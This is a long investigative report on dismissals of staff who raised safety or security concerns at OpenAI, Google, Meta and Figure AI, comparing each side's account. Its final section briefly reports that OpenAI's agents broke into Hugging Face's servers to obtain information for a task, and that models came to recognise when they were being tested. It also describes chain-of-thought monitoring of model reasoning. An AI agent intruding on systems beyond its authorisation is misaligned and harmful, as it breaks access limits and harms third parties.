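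Google's motive is somewhat clearer in Lemoine's case. Its executives had his document on sentience from April, but Google did not put him on leave until June, after he had approached people outside the company, and it fired him in July. This timing suggests that Google tolerated his belief but objected to his disclosures. One disclosure was to Congress, but the timing does not show which one troubled Google most.

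## Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov at OpenAI, 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was not clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later described in detail what OpenAI had accused him of. Izmailov has given no comparable account, so most of the public evidence concerns Aschenbrenner.

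Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Izmailov worked on reasoning but had also spent time on the safety team.

Early coverage linked the firings to OpenAI's internal politics. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and The Information described Aschenbrenner as Sutskever's ally. It also reported that the firings were among the first staff changes to become public since Altman regained his board seat in March, after an investigation led by the board cleared him. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* placed the firings "after an internal power struggle". Silicon UK, citing The Information,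 reported that OpenAI had carried out an internal investigation before the firings. OpenAI did not immediately answer Hemmadi's questions for *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (2024).

### The security memo and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner gave Patel his account in an interview published in June 2024. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its main algorithmic secrets or its model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and most of them told him it was helpful.

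A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had begun to press them about security. HR gave him a formal warning for sending the memo to the board. He said the HR representative told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted to Patel that he had raised security repeatedly and had not always been diplomatic.

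Patel suggested a possible defence of OpenAI, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command, but didn't find it very convincing. A board exists to supervise managers, and it can't do that well if it hears about security only from them. Managers may reasonably want an employee to come to them first, but Aschenbrenner says he had already shown the memo to some of them. He also had fewer ways to raise a concern than OpenAI's staff have now, because the anonymous Integrity Line opened only in April 2024, the month the company fired him. Whether the law protects a memo to an employee's own board is a separate question.

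HR may have had a better point than the remark about racism that Aschenbrenner remembers, which sounds absurd as he tells it and which Zvi called absurd. The New York Times noted, in a story on OpenAI's security reprinted by The Star, that federal and California law forbid the company to deny people jobs because of their nationality. If the memo proposed screening out Chinese researchers, HR had a legal reason to object. Aschenbrenner described no such proposal, and the memo has never become public.

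He also gave no date for the memo or the warning, though the date would help explain the leadership's reaction. If he wrote to directors before November 2023, some of them may have been among those who fired Altman that month. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Her testimony makes it easier to believe that executives resented an employee who gave directors information they could use against them. But she was explaining why the board removed Altman, so her remarks are not evidence of what HR said to Aschenbrenner or why the company later fired him.

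### The lawyer's questions

According to Aschenbrenner, his dismissal began when he was asked to talk to a lawyer, and the conversation quickly turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work), how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

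The background to the loyalty question was a letter that almost all of OpenAI's employees signed while Altman was out, demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign it, despite what he described as pressure to do so. He told Patel that he agreed the directors should probably go because they had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter included no demand for an independent board to replace them.

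The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI was purging people who had failed to support Altman. According to Aschenbrenner, Leike had not signed either, and he stayed until he chose to leave in May. Sutskever, whose faction Aschenbrenner supposedly belonged to, did sign, and testified at the Musk trial that he had done so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. So refusing to sign did not automatically cost people their jobs, though a junior researcher was much easier to fire than a team leader whose departure would make the news.

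Aschenbrenner said that after the interview, OpenAI spoke to a couple of his colleagues, went through all his digital records from his time there, found the alleged leak in them and fired him. Zvi called this a fishing expedition, and the order of events in Aschenbrenner's account suggests that the company investigated him before it knew of any offence. But OpenAI may have been looking for the source of another leak, perhaps one that involved Izmailov, and come across Aschenbrenner's document in the process, though such a search wouldn't obviously require a lawyer to ask about an employee's opinions on government and AGI. Aschenbrenner did not say what had prompted the investigation, and he may not know.

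### The document he shared

The document OpenAI objected to contained ideas about the preparation, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner said he spent about a day on it a couple of months after the superalignment team was announced, which would be around September 2023. He shared it with three outside researchers for comment, something he said OpenAI's staff did all the time.

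Aschenbrenner had first checked the document for sensitive material and removed a mention of a future computing cluster from the copy for outsiders. The document also linked to some internal slides, which the outside readers could not open. He shared it using a Google Doc and his OpenAI email address, which would have been a poor way to hide what he was doing. If this account is accurate, he was sharing work openly and trying to follow the rules, though he may have misjudged what they allowed.

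Aschenbrenner said that when he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He answered that the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year plan in 2023, which already pointed to 2027, and that Altman said similar things in public all the time.

Aschenbrenner's answer is good but incomplete. A public goal of solving a research problem within four years is not quite the same as an internal expectation that AGI will arrive by then, although most readers would have inferred the expectation from the goal. The second half of the line may matter more. If he was telling outsiders that OpenAI had set no timelines for its safety preparations, he was revealing something embarrassing about the company's internal planning that they could not have learned from the public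 announcement. Even so, it is hard to see how a competitor could have gained much from the line, and dismissal seems severe unless the document contained something worse that Aschenbrenner left out.

Outsiders can also judge a rule more easily when they can see how the company applied it to other people. If researchers who had not raised concerns sent similar drafts outside OpenAI and kept their jobs, the company's explanation looks weak. Aschenbrenner said he had discussed the firing with a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought it insane, but he did not name them or say whether any had shared similar documents. People also tend to be sympathetic when talking to a friend who has just lost his job.

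### The other accusations and the sentence about a warning

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI made two further complaints when it fired him. One was that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation, because at first he could not remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed the ideas with some outside researchers. He replied that the document was more than six months old and had seemed too trivial to remember. This is plausible, and the company could look up the recipients in his account anyway. But an investigator who already distrusted him could have mistaken forgetfulness for evasion, which employers often treat as worse than the original offence.

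The company also told Aschenbrenner that it didn't like how he engaged on policy. It cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his prediction that governments would take over the development of AGI, and a private message he had sent a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. This accusation is more revealing than the others because it concerns an opinion rather than a secret. If OpenAI really included it among the grounds for firing him, it objected to more than the leak.

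Aschenbrenner had given OpenAI plenty of other reasons to fire him. He told Patel that he had pressed the leadership to keep the company's public promises and had asked whether building the infrastructure for AGI with authoritarian governments was in the national interest. He thought OpenAI could fairly have told him that it was letting him go because it no longer trusted him to follow the company line, but he objected to being accused of leaking. In California, OpenAI could have fired him without giving any reason.

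Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that when OpenAI fired him, someone there told him the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked him to clarify later in the interview, he worded it slightly differently, saying the reason was the warning he had received for the memo.

Many companies punish a first offence with a warning and a second with dismissal. An HR representative who had the earlier warning on file might well have told Aschenbrenner that he already had one, so this time he would lose his job. This could have sounded routine to the representative, but to Aschenbrenner it meant that the company was firing him for writing to the board. In a sense he was right, because writing to the board was the first offence. If a company treats a complaint as an offence and counts it towards a dismissal, it cannot fairly say that the complaint played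 no part.

The routine explanation also depends on the order of events. If Aschenbrenner shared the document before HR warned him, he was not ignoring the warning, and OpenAI had less reason to treat the sharing as a second offense. He gave a rough date for the document but none for the warning, so the order is unknown.

News reports have tended to simplify the dispute. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, omits the leak, though the article explains it. Aschenbrenner himself said only that the memo was a major reason for his firing, and that without it he would have received just a warning over the document. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had fired both men over leaks to journalists, which is a mistake or at least an unsupported addition. Aschenbrenner says he was accused of leaking to researchers.

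### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI took about a month to respond publicly to the interview. It did not respond to Transformer in June, and Zvi had seen no denial more than a week after the podcast appeared. It replied in July through a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, in the New York Times story about a hack of the company. Bourgeois said OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

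The Star's copy of the story ends her statement there. A fuller copy in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), also includes her saying that the disputed claims included his descriptions of OpenAI's security, notably of the hack, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". A spokesperson also disputed his account of the circumstances of his departure, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025).

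Bourgeois clearly denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns caused the firing, and that denial deserves as much weight as his assertion that they did. But it didn't address most of his account. Bourgeois neither confirmed nor denied that HR had warned him for writing to the board, that a lawyer had asked about his loyalty, or that someone had told him the memo turned a warning into a firing.

The two sides may mean different things when they say what led to the firing. If OpenAI sees the document as the offence that started the dismissal process, it can sincerely say that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner can say that the document alone would not have got him fired. In that case the firing had a mixed motive, and the two sides agree about what happened more than their public statements suggest.

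### Which security incident?

In their dispute over the hack, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may have been talking about different events. According to the Times, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not report the hack to the FBI.

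Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team when it was new, and OpenAI announced that team in July. He told Patel that the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, so he must have been working at OpenAI at the time, but the hack was over by then. The Times reporters wrote that he had alluded to the hack on the podcast, and Bourgeois answered as though he had. If he did mean the hack, his chronology is wrong, and a mistake about the event that supposedly led him to go to the board would make the rest of his account less credible.

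Aschenbrenner more likely had a later incident in mind. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at that point was not the major security incident he was referring to. The footnote doesn't identify the item or the right incident. If there was a second incident, OpenAI's rebuttal is accurate about the hack but irrelevant to the memo. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether it had another serious incident in the second half of 2023, though it has less reason to disclose that than to correct him about the first.

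Either way, others shared his general worry. The Times reported that the hack had left some employees afraid that China could steal the company's technology, and had exposed disagreements over how seriously OpenAI took security. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, replied that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, thought in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do great harm to society. That doesn't really address Aschenbrenner's concern, which was mainly about the much more powerful models he expected in a few years. Only people with access to OpenAI's defences could say how good they were in 2023.

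### The two versions side by side

| | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared document | He sent it to three outside researchers after removing sensitive material, as colleagues often did | By his account, it told staff this was a leak. It has not described the document in public | The copy the researchers received, and the rules on sharing at the time |
| The memo | He sent it to a couple of board members | It accepts that he raised security concerns, including with the board | The memo, with its date |
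| The HR warning | HR warned him for sending the memo to the board | No public answer | The written warning |
| The investigation | A lawyer asked about his loyalty and his opinions | No public answer on the questions. By his account, it found him unforthcoming | The lawyer's notes, and whatever request started the inquiry |
| The decision | The company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him | His concerns did not lead to his departure | Notes of the dismissal meeting, and messages between the people who decided |
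| The security incident | It came a few weeks after he wrote the memo | The early 2023 hack came before he joined, and the board knew of it | OpenAI's record of security incidents in 2023 |

Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised his concerns with the board. He admits sharing the document, and OpenAI has not denied his account of how he did so. The dispute is over whether sharing it broke a rule and why the punishment was dismissal.

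The written warning would probably be the most useful of these records. If HR warned Aschenbrenner for contacting directors, and the people who fired him relied on that warning, his case is strong. If the warning concerned something else, such as careless handling of security details or abuse of a colleague, he has described it misleadingly and OpenAI's denial looks much more credible. OpenAI could presumably produce the warning, as could Aschenbrenner if he kept a copy. Neither has done so, and no court or regulator is known to have examined the dismissal.

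The timing doesn't clearly support either side. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner months after the warning, and had promoted him "just a few months before" the firing, apparently after the warning. Sutskever supported the promotion and said the company was lucky to have him. This makes poor performance an unlikely reason for the firing. If the promotion did come after the warning, it also suggests that not everyone in charge held a grudge over the memo. By April, however, Sutskever had lost much of his influence, so his good opinion may not have helped.

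Zvi suspected that OpenAI had timed the firing to fall just before Aschenbrenner's vesting cliff so that it could use his unvested equity as leverage. That doesn't fit with OpenAI's exit terms, which until May 2024 threatened even vested equity and so gave the company leverage over departing staff whether or not they had passed their cliff.

### Aschenbrenner's credibility and incentives

Aschenbrenner is the only witness to much of this, so his reliability matters. Goldman spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and Silicon Valley insiders. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, remembered him immediately offering to take responsibility for a neglected project to watermark ChatGPT's text. A current OpenAI researcher recalled that he was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found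 alarming". These descriptions are broadly consistent with each other and with his own admission that he had ruffled feathers. They make it more plausible that his managers were tired of him, which could have contributed to the firing whatever the merits of the memo.

Several researchers told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had revealed how many GPUs (specialised chips) OpenAI had to Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, at a holiday party. Two people said they had heard him say it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied this through representatives, and Aschenbrenner's representative said he had only ever discussed trends that anyone could work out from public information. Goldman reported that the alleged remark was not the reason for the firing. If true, it casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's portrayal of himself as careful with secrets, but it can't show that the document he shared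 was a leak. The witnesses were anonymous and were recalling a casual conversation, probably almost two years later.

Aschenbrenner's financial interests are easier to establish. The interview appeared alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he argued that AGI was coming soon and that America had to beat China to it. At the same time, he launched a hedge fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Saying that OpenAI fired him for warning about foreign spies was better publicity for the essay than saying he had been careless with a document. Some former colleagues told Goldman they suspected him of preparing the project while he still worked at OpenAI, though the company has not publicly accused him of that.

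On the other hand, Aschenbrenner gave up his equity because he would not sign OpenAI's exit papers, which is some evidence that he was sincere. It would be stronger evidence if he hadn't been about to publish a long essay on the AI companies, which would have been hard to promote freely if he had promised not to criticise OpenAI. The fund was new then, so he couldn't have known how well it would do. His incentives are a good reason to want documents before fully accepting his account, but they don't explain away its details, several of which OpenAI could easily have contradicted.

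### What is known about Izmailov

Much less is publicly known about Pavel Izmailov's firing. The Information's source said OpenAI had fired him for alleged leaking, and Bourgeois's statement was only about Aschenbrenner. The 2025 and 2026 reporting by Goldman and Fortune adds nothing about why he was fired. His CV later listed a job at Anthropic, working on methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Anthropic's decision to hire him suggests that it did not consider him a serious security risk, though it may have known little more about the accusation than the public did.

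Izmailov's silence does not show whether he had a better or worse case than Aschenbrenner. He may have signed an agreement that forbids him to talk, decided that a public fight would hurt his career, or wanted to get on with his research. He may also have done what OpenAI accused him of. The public knows Aschenbrenner's version because he had unusual reasons to speak and had refused to sign the exit papers.

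There is also no public evidence that Izmailov had complained about safety or security. He and Aschenbrenner often appear together in lists of safety researchers whom OpenAI pushed out, but by April 2024 Izmailov was working on reasoning, and his time on the safety team doesn't make him a critic of the company. If he had never complained and had done roughly what Aschenbrenner did, his firing would provide the comparison missing from Aschenbrenner's case and support OpenAI's claim that it was punishing leaks. If he had leaked something far more serious, outsiders could learn little from his firing about how the company treated a brainstorming document. If he had raised concerns privately, the two firings together would look more like retaliation.

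## Dismissals explained by conduct or performance at OpenAI, Meta and Figure AI

In three firings from 2025 and 2026, the companies gave reasons that leave less evidence than a leak, where there is at least a document to look for and usually a record of who received it. OpenAI told a policy executive that she had discriminated against a colleague. Meta and the robot maker Figure AI each said they had fired a man for poor performance. Figure does not develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and is included only because its case is in court.

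### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced a plan to relax some of ChatGPT's safety restrictions, which would let verified adults have erotic conversations with it, according to The American Bazaar. Beiermeister criticised this "adult mode" inside the company. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the firing in February.

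OpenAI told her it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She told the Journal that the allegation that she had discriminated against anyone was "absolutely false". OpenAI says her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*.

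The public evidence that OpenAI fired Beiermeister for opposing the adult mode is thin, though the suspicion is understandable. Most headlines put her opposition next to the firing, and Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* ran under the words "This is shady". Objecting to risky features is a normal part of a policy executive's job, and companies often overrule such executives without firing them. Nobody has published the date of the colleague's complaint. If he complained before she began to object to the adult mode, he can hardly have been responding to her objections, and even if he complained afterwards, the complaint could still be genuine.

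OpenAI has published no details of the alleged discrimination, but the colleague has a claim to privacy, and Beiermeister could sue over a detailed public accusation. Her denial is weak evidence, since few people would publicly admit to discrimination. The colleague may have complained in good faith, and managers may still have punished Beiermeister more harshly because they were tired of her objections. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated other executives after similar complaints to test this.

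The adult mode was still only a plan when OpenAI fired her. What happened to it later is relevant to whether she was right to oppose it, but hardly relevant to why she was fired. There is no public sign that she has sued, so the dispute consists of two short statements and some anonymous accounts given to one newspaper.

### What Attaullah Baig says he reported at WhatsApp

The dispute between Attaullah Baig and Meta is far better documented, though mostly by Baig. He joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021 after security jobs at companies including PayPal and Capital One. His concerns were about the safety of users' data and accounts, not AI models. He sued Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and four WhatsApp managers on 8 September 2025. Much of the 115-page complaint appears in Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025). Its claims are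 allegations except where Meta has accepted them.

Baig and Meta also disagree about what his job was. Baig calls himself WhatsApp's former head of security. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that a WhatsApp spokesperson told reporters he was a level 1 software engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer responded with emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people in large companies often have a working title that sounds more senior than their pay grade.

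Soon after he arrived, Baig took part in a red-team exercise, in which staff pose as attackers to find weaknesses. He says it showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He thought this broke a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under which Facebook (now Meta) had paid a $5 billion penalty and promised to protect privacy better.

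Baig says he raised the matter with a supervisor, Suren Verma, about five times in a year. In August 2022 he told Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, that the service had ten engineers working on security when companies of its size needed about two hundred. Cathcart asked for a written account, and Baig produced a document listing six failures. According to the document, WhatsApp had no full inventory of the data it collected or where it stored them, could not tell who was looking at them, and did too little to stop attackers from taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

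The larger figure of 500,000 accounts a day, which made the headlines, is an extrapolation. In 2024 Baig's team released a tool for recovering stolen accounts to 5 percent of users, and it recovered about 25,000 accounts a day. Multiplying by twenty gives 500,000. The extrapolation is reasonable if the 5 percent were typical users and the tool was not also clearing a backlog of old thefts, but the complaint's explanation of the number does not establish either point.

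Baig's retaliation claim depends partly on when he made his reports and when, by his account, his ratings changed.

| Date | What Baig says he reported | What he says managers did |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2022 | The document on six failures, then a presentation to about ten executives | First negative feedback, then a verbal warning about how he spoke to colleagues |
| February and March 2023 | A further warning to Meta's central security team | Annual rating lowered from "Exceeds" to "Consistently Meets Expectations", with no promotion |
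| January 2024 | A letter to Zuckerberg and Meta's top lawyer, alleging that the central team had falsified security reports | |
| May to August 2024 | Continued reports about compliance | A new manager cited "serious collaboration issues" and gave him his first "Below Expectations" |
| November and December 2024 | A filing with the SEC, then a second letter telling Zuckerberg about it | The manager withdrew the account recovery tool |
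| January 2025 | A retaliation complaint to the Labor Department | |
| 10 February 2025 | | Notice of dismissal for poor performance, as part of wider layoffs |

### Baig's performance record

Carl Woog, WhatsApp's head of communications, responded to the suit by saying Baig was following "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. Meta also denied retaliating against Baig (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*).

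Parts of Baig's own account support Meta's case. He describes more than two years of criticism from many people, including two supervisors, members of the central security team and a new manager based in London. One colleague told him in July 2023 not to be "the guy that people hate to work with". The new manager gave him the "Below Expectations" rating three months before he went to the SEC, so it can't have been punishment for that filing, though it could have been punishment for his earlier reports inside the company.

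Other details help Baig's case. In June 2022 his direct supervisor, Pinaki Mukerji, had praised his "extreme focus and clarity". On 26 September Verma allegedly called the document on the six failures "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and said a vice president would fire Baig for writing it. Three days later Mukerji gave Baig his first bad feedback. The complaint also says the document circulated on 8 September, which would put the feedback three weeks after it, but the change was abrupt either way.

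Baig received a verbal warning that November. He says his supervisors refused to give examples of his alleged rudeness, saying everything was confidential. One of the few specific criticisms was that he had asked the payments team, "Do you understand the risks here?" He also says an HR representative admitted that the feedback was too generic to act on and that its timing was suspicious, since the alleged misconduct began in July but nobody reported it until October. If she said this, it would be valuable evidence, but so far Baig is the only source for it.

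His record shows why outsiders struggle to judge whether poor performance was the real reason for a firing. A security manager has to tell colleagues that their systems are unsafe, and they will often take it badly. They may sincerely remember as an insult what he meant as a warning. Verma alledgedly told him in March 2023 that he would probably have received the second-highest rating, "Greatly Exceeds Expectations", without the "collaboration issues". That suggests his managers had few objections to his technical work and objected mainly to how he dealt with people. But his dealings with people consisted largely of raising the concerns for which he says they punished him. Even a complete set of reviews might not show whether his managers objected to his manner or to the concerns themselves.

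The reviews also come from the managers Baig accuses. In May 2023, he and Meta signed a tolling agreement, which pauses legal deadlines while the two sides talk, and they extended it nine times. Meta's lawyers therefore knew for well over a year and a half that he might sue. This gave Meta reason to be careful about firing him, but also reason to compile extensive records against him first.

The ratings of Baig's colleagues would be more useful than another look at his own. Meta dismissed him in a round of performance-based layoffs, so other managers must have had similar ratings. Meta's explanation would look much stronger if it dismissed most of them too, while Baig's would if it kept several. The complaint quotes unnamed "internal sources" as saying that Meta had to "go to extreme lengths to justify" his inclusion, but these are anonymous colleagues quoted by his own lawyers, and their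 account is weaker evidence than a list of which managers with similar ratings Meta dismissed or kept.

### What the Labor Department and the court have decided

Baig first took his retaliation claim to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that handles many whistleblower complaints. WhatsApp's spokesperson said the department had dismissed it. In his suit, Baig said more than 180 days had passed without a final decision, which allowed him to move the claim to federal court. These statements may both be true, because an employee who objects to OSHA's finding can ask for a hearing before a judge in the department, and the finding is not final while that goes on. Even if OSHA dismissed the complaint, the public doesn't know whether the agency looked into Meta's motive or found that the law didn't cover Baig's reports.

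In the court's first ruling, on 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). Baig had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of SEC rules. Beeler found that the facts he alleged did not show that he had reported breaches of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, and would not amount to securities fraud or wire fraud. According to Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, she also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

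Baig had mostly told his managers that WhatsApp was breaking a privacy order, but he was suing under a law meant to protect investors. OnLabor's *March 25, 2026* (2026) states the holding in legal terms, that he had not plausibly alleged "protected activity". At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Beeler therefore did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure or whether Baig was bad at his job, and Meta won without having to prove anything about his performance.

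She dismissed the case without prejudice, so Baig could rewrite the complaint and try again. By autumn 2026 he was on his fourth version. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it repeated theories she had already rejected. Meta also argued that Baig still hadn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. There is no public sign of a ruling on that request.

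Baig may find it difficult to answer Meta's point about knowledge. His managers knew about his internal warnings, many of which he addressed to them, but the court doubted that the law protects those warnings. He told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing, but it isn't clear that Zuckerberg had any part in choosing whom to lay off. So Baig may need to show that the people who chose knew about the filing.

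Whether Baig's warnings were accurate is also unsettled. Hendrix, citing the Washington Post, wrote that FTC and SEC staff had interviewed him. Regulators interview many people whose tips lead to no action, so the interviews show only that the agencies had some interest in his claims.

### Robert Gruendel and the strength of Figure's robots

Figure AI builds humanoid robots that it hopes to sell for workplaces and homes. Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer with more than twenty years' experience, was its head of product safety. He sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal district where Baig had sued Meta. His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

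In the best-known allegation, Gruendel says he warned top executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the filing, traces this claim to tests in which the Figure 02 model produced more than enough force to cause such a fracture. Gruendel also says Figure rejected several of his proposals to reduce the danger because it wanted to get a humanoid robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

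A measurement like this is much easier to check than whether Baig was rude to the payments team, because an independent laboratory could repeat the test. The result would not by itself show that the robot was unsafe to sell, since plenty of factory robots could kill a person and manufacturers keep them behind fences or stop them when someone comes near. But a fence is little use around a robot meant to do housework, so Gruendel's concern about robots for the home is serious even if no customer has been hurt. Outsiders can't see what Figure planned to do about the force.

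According to the complaint, Figure told Gruendel that it was letting him go because of a change in business direction. After he sued, the company said it had fired him for poor performance. It called his allegations false and promised to discredit them in court.

Figure's two reasons for firing Gruendel, a change of direction and poor performance, don't fit together very well. A change of direction implies that the company no longer needed his job done, while poor performance implies that it did. Changing the explanation invites the suspicion that neither reason is true, but managers often give a gentle reason to spare an employee's feelings and avoid an argument, then give the harsher one when he sues. Gruendel's reviews from before September should show which is more likely. If nobody had criticised his work until he complained about safety, Figure will have trouble defending its claim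 of poor performance.

The firing also came at an awkward time for the company. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reported that the suit came two months after a funding round that valued Figure at $39 billion, about fifteen times its value in early 2024. Executives raising money at that valuation have an obvious reason to dislike written warnings about fractured skulls. But a company growing that fast also changes its plans often, so the timing gives some support to the first reason as well.

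The press has not reported a ruling, a settlement or a counterclaim by Figure. Gruendel's account of the tests, the warnings and the dismissal is therefore still an allegation, as is the company's account of his performance.

### What a lawsuit can bring out

A company can give a newspaper a one-sentence answer, but it has a harder time saying so little in court. If a suit survives the early motions, the defendant has to admit or deny each allegation, and each side can then demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The most useful documents for Baig would be the messages about who should go on the layoff list, and for Gruendel, the test reports and whatever his managers wrote about him in the days before they fired him.

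On the day Baig sued, the court noted that his case might fall under its initial discovery protocols for employment disputes, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). Protocols of this kind require both sides to exchange basic records, such as personnel files and performance reviews, early in the case and without a formal request. The records go to the other side's lawyers, not the public, but they tend to appear later as exhibits if the case continues.

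A suit also forces the employee to be specific. Baig's complaint contains dates, names and quotations that his former managers could contradict, whereas most people who complain to a reporter can stay vague. His lawyers signed it, and a court can penalise lawyers who make factual claims without a reasonable basis. But they wrote it to win the case, so they quote his managers' most damaging remarks without their replies and describe nearly every criticism of him as part of a campaign. A reader who sees only this account, without hearing from Mukerji or Verma, will naturally start to side with Baig.

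Many suits end before a court weighs the evidence. The parties may settle privately, as Google did with Laurence Berland, or a judge may decide that the law doesn't cover the employee's report. More than a year after Baig sued, he was still rewriting his complaint, and Meta's reported arguments were about what the law protects and what his managers knew. The public has learned a great deal about Baig's account but almost nothing about how Meta chose the people it laid off.

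## Three OpenAI safety researchers fired in 2026: the two accounts

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI defended the decision in several statements over the next eight days, and on 8 October the three published a letter and separate posts on X. Neither side released any of the underlying records. A later report on Signal chats and official inquiries added details, but both sides had given the main points of their accounts by 9 October.

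OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers that summer to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident, with Korbak as the technical contact. METR released a detailed report in late August. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the report revealed more about the scale of the attack, though the report described the investigation as "brief".

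### The three researchers' jobs

Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. People or other programs can check this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. That helps only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing, and some newer designs may put less of the reasoning into words. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October, that before joining OpenAI they had started a position paper on the subject with authors from across the industry.

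Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. He co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and helped look for the root cause of a drop in monitorability in the company's newest models, the Astra family. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, and was among the first to notice that models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them. At OpenAI he studied how models come to pursue aims their developers did not intend, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

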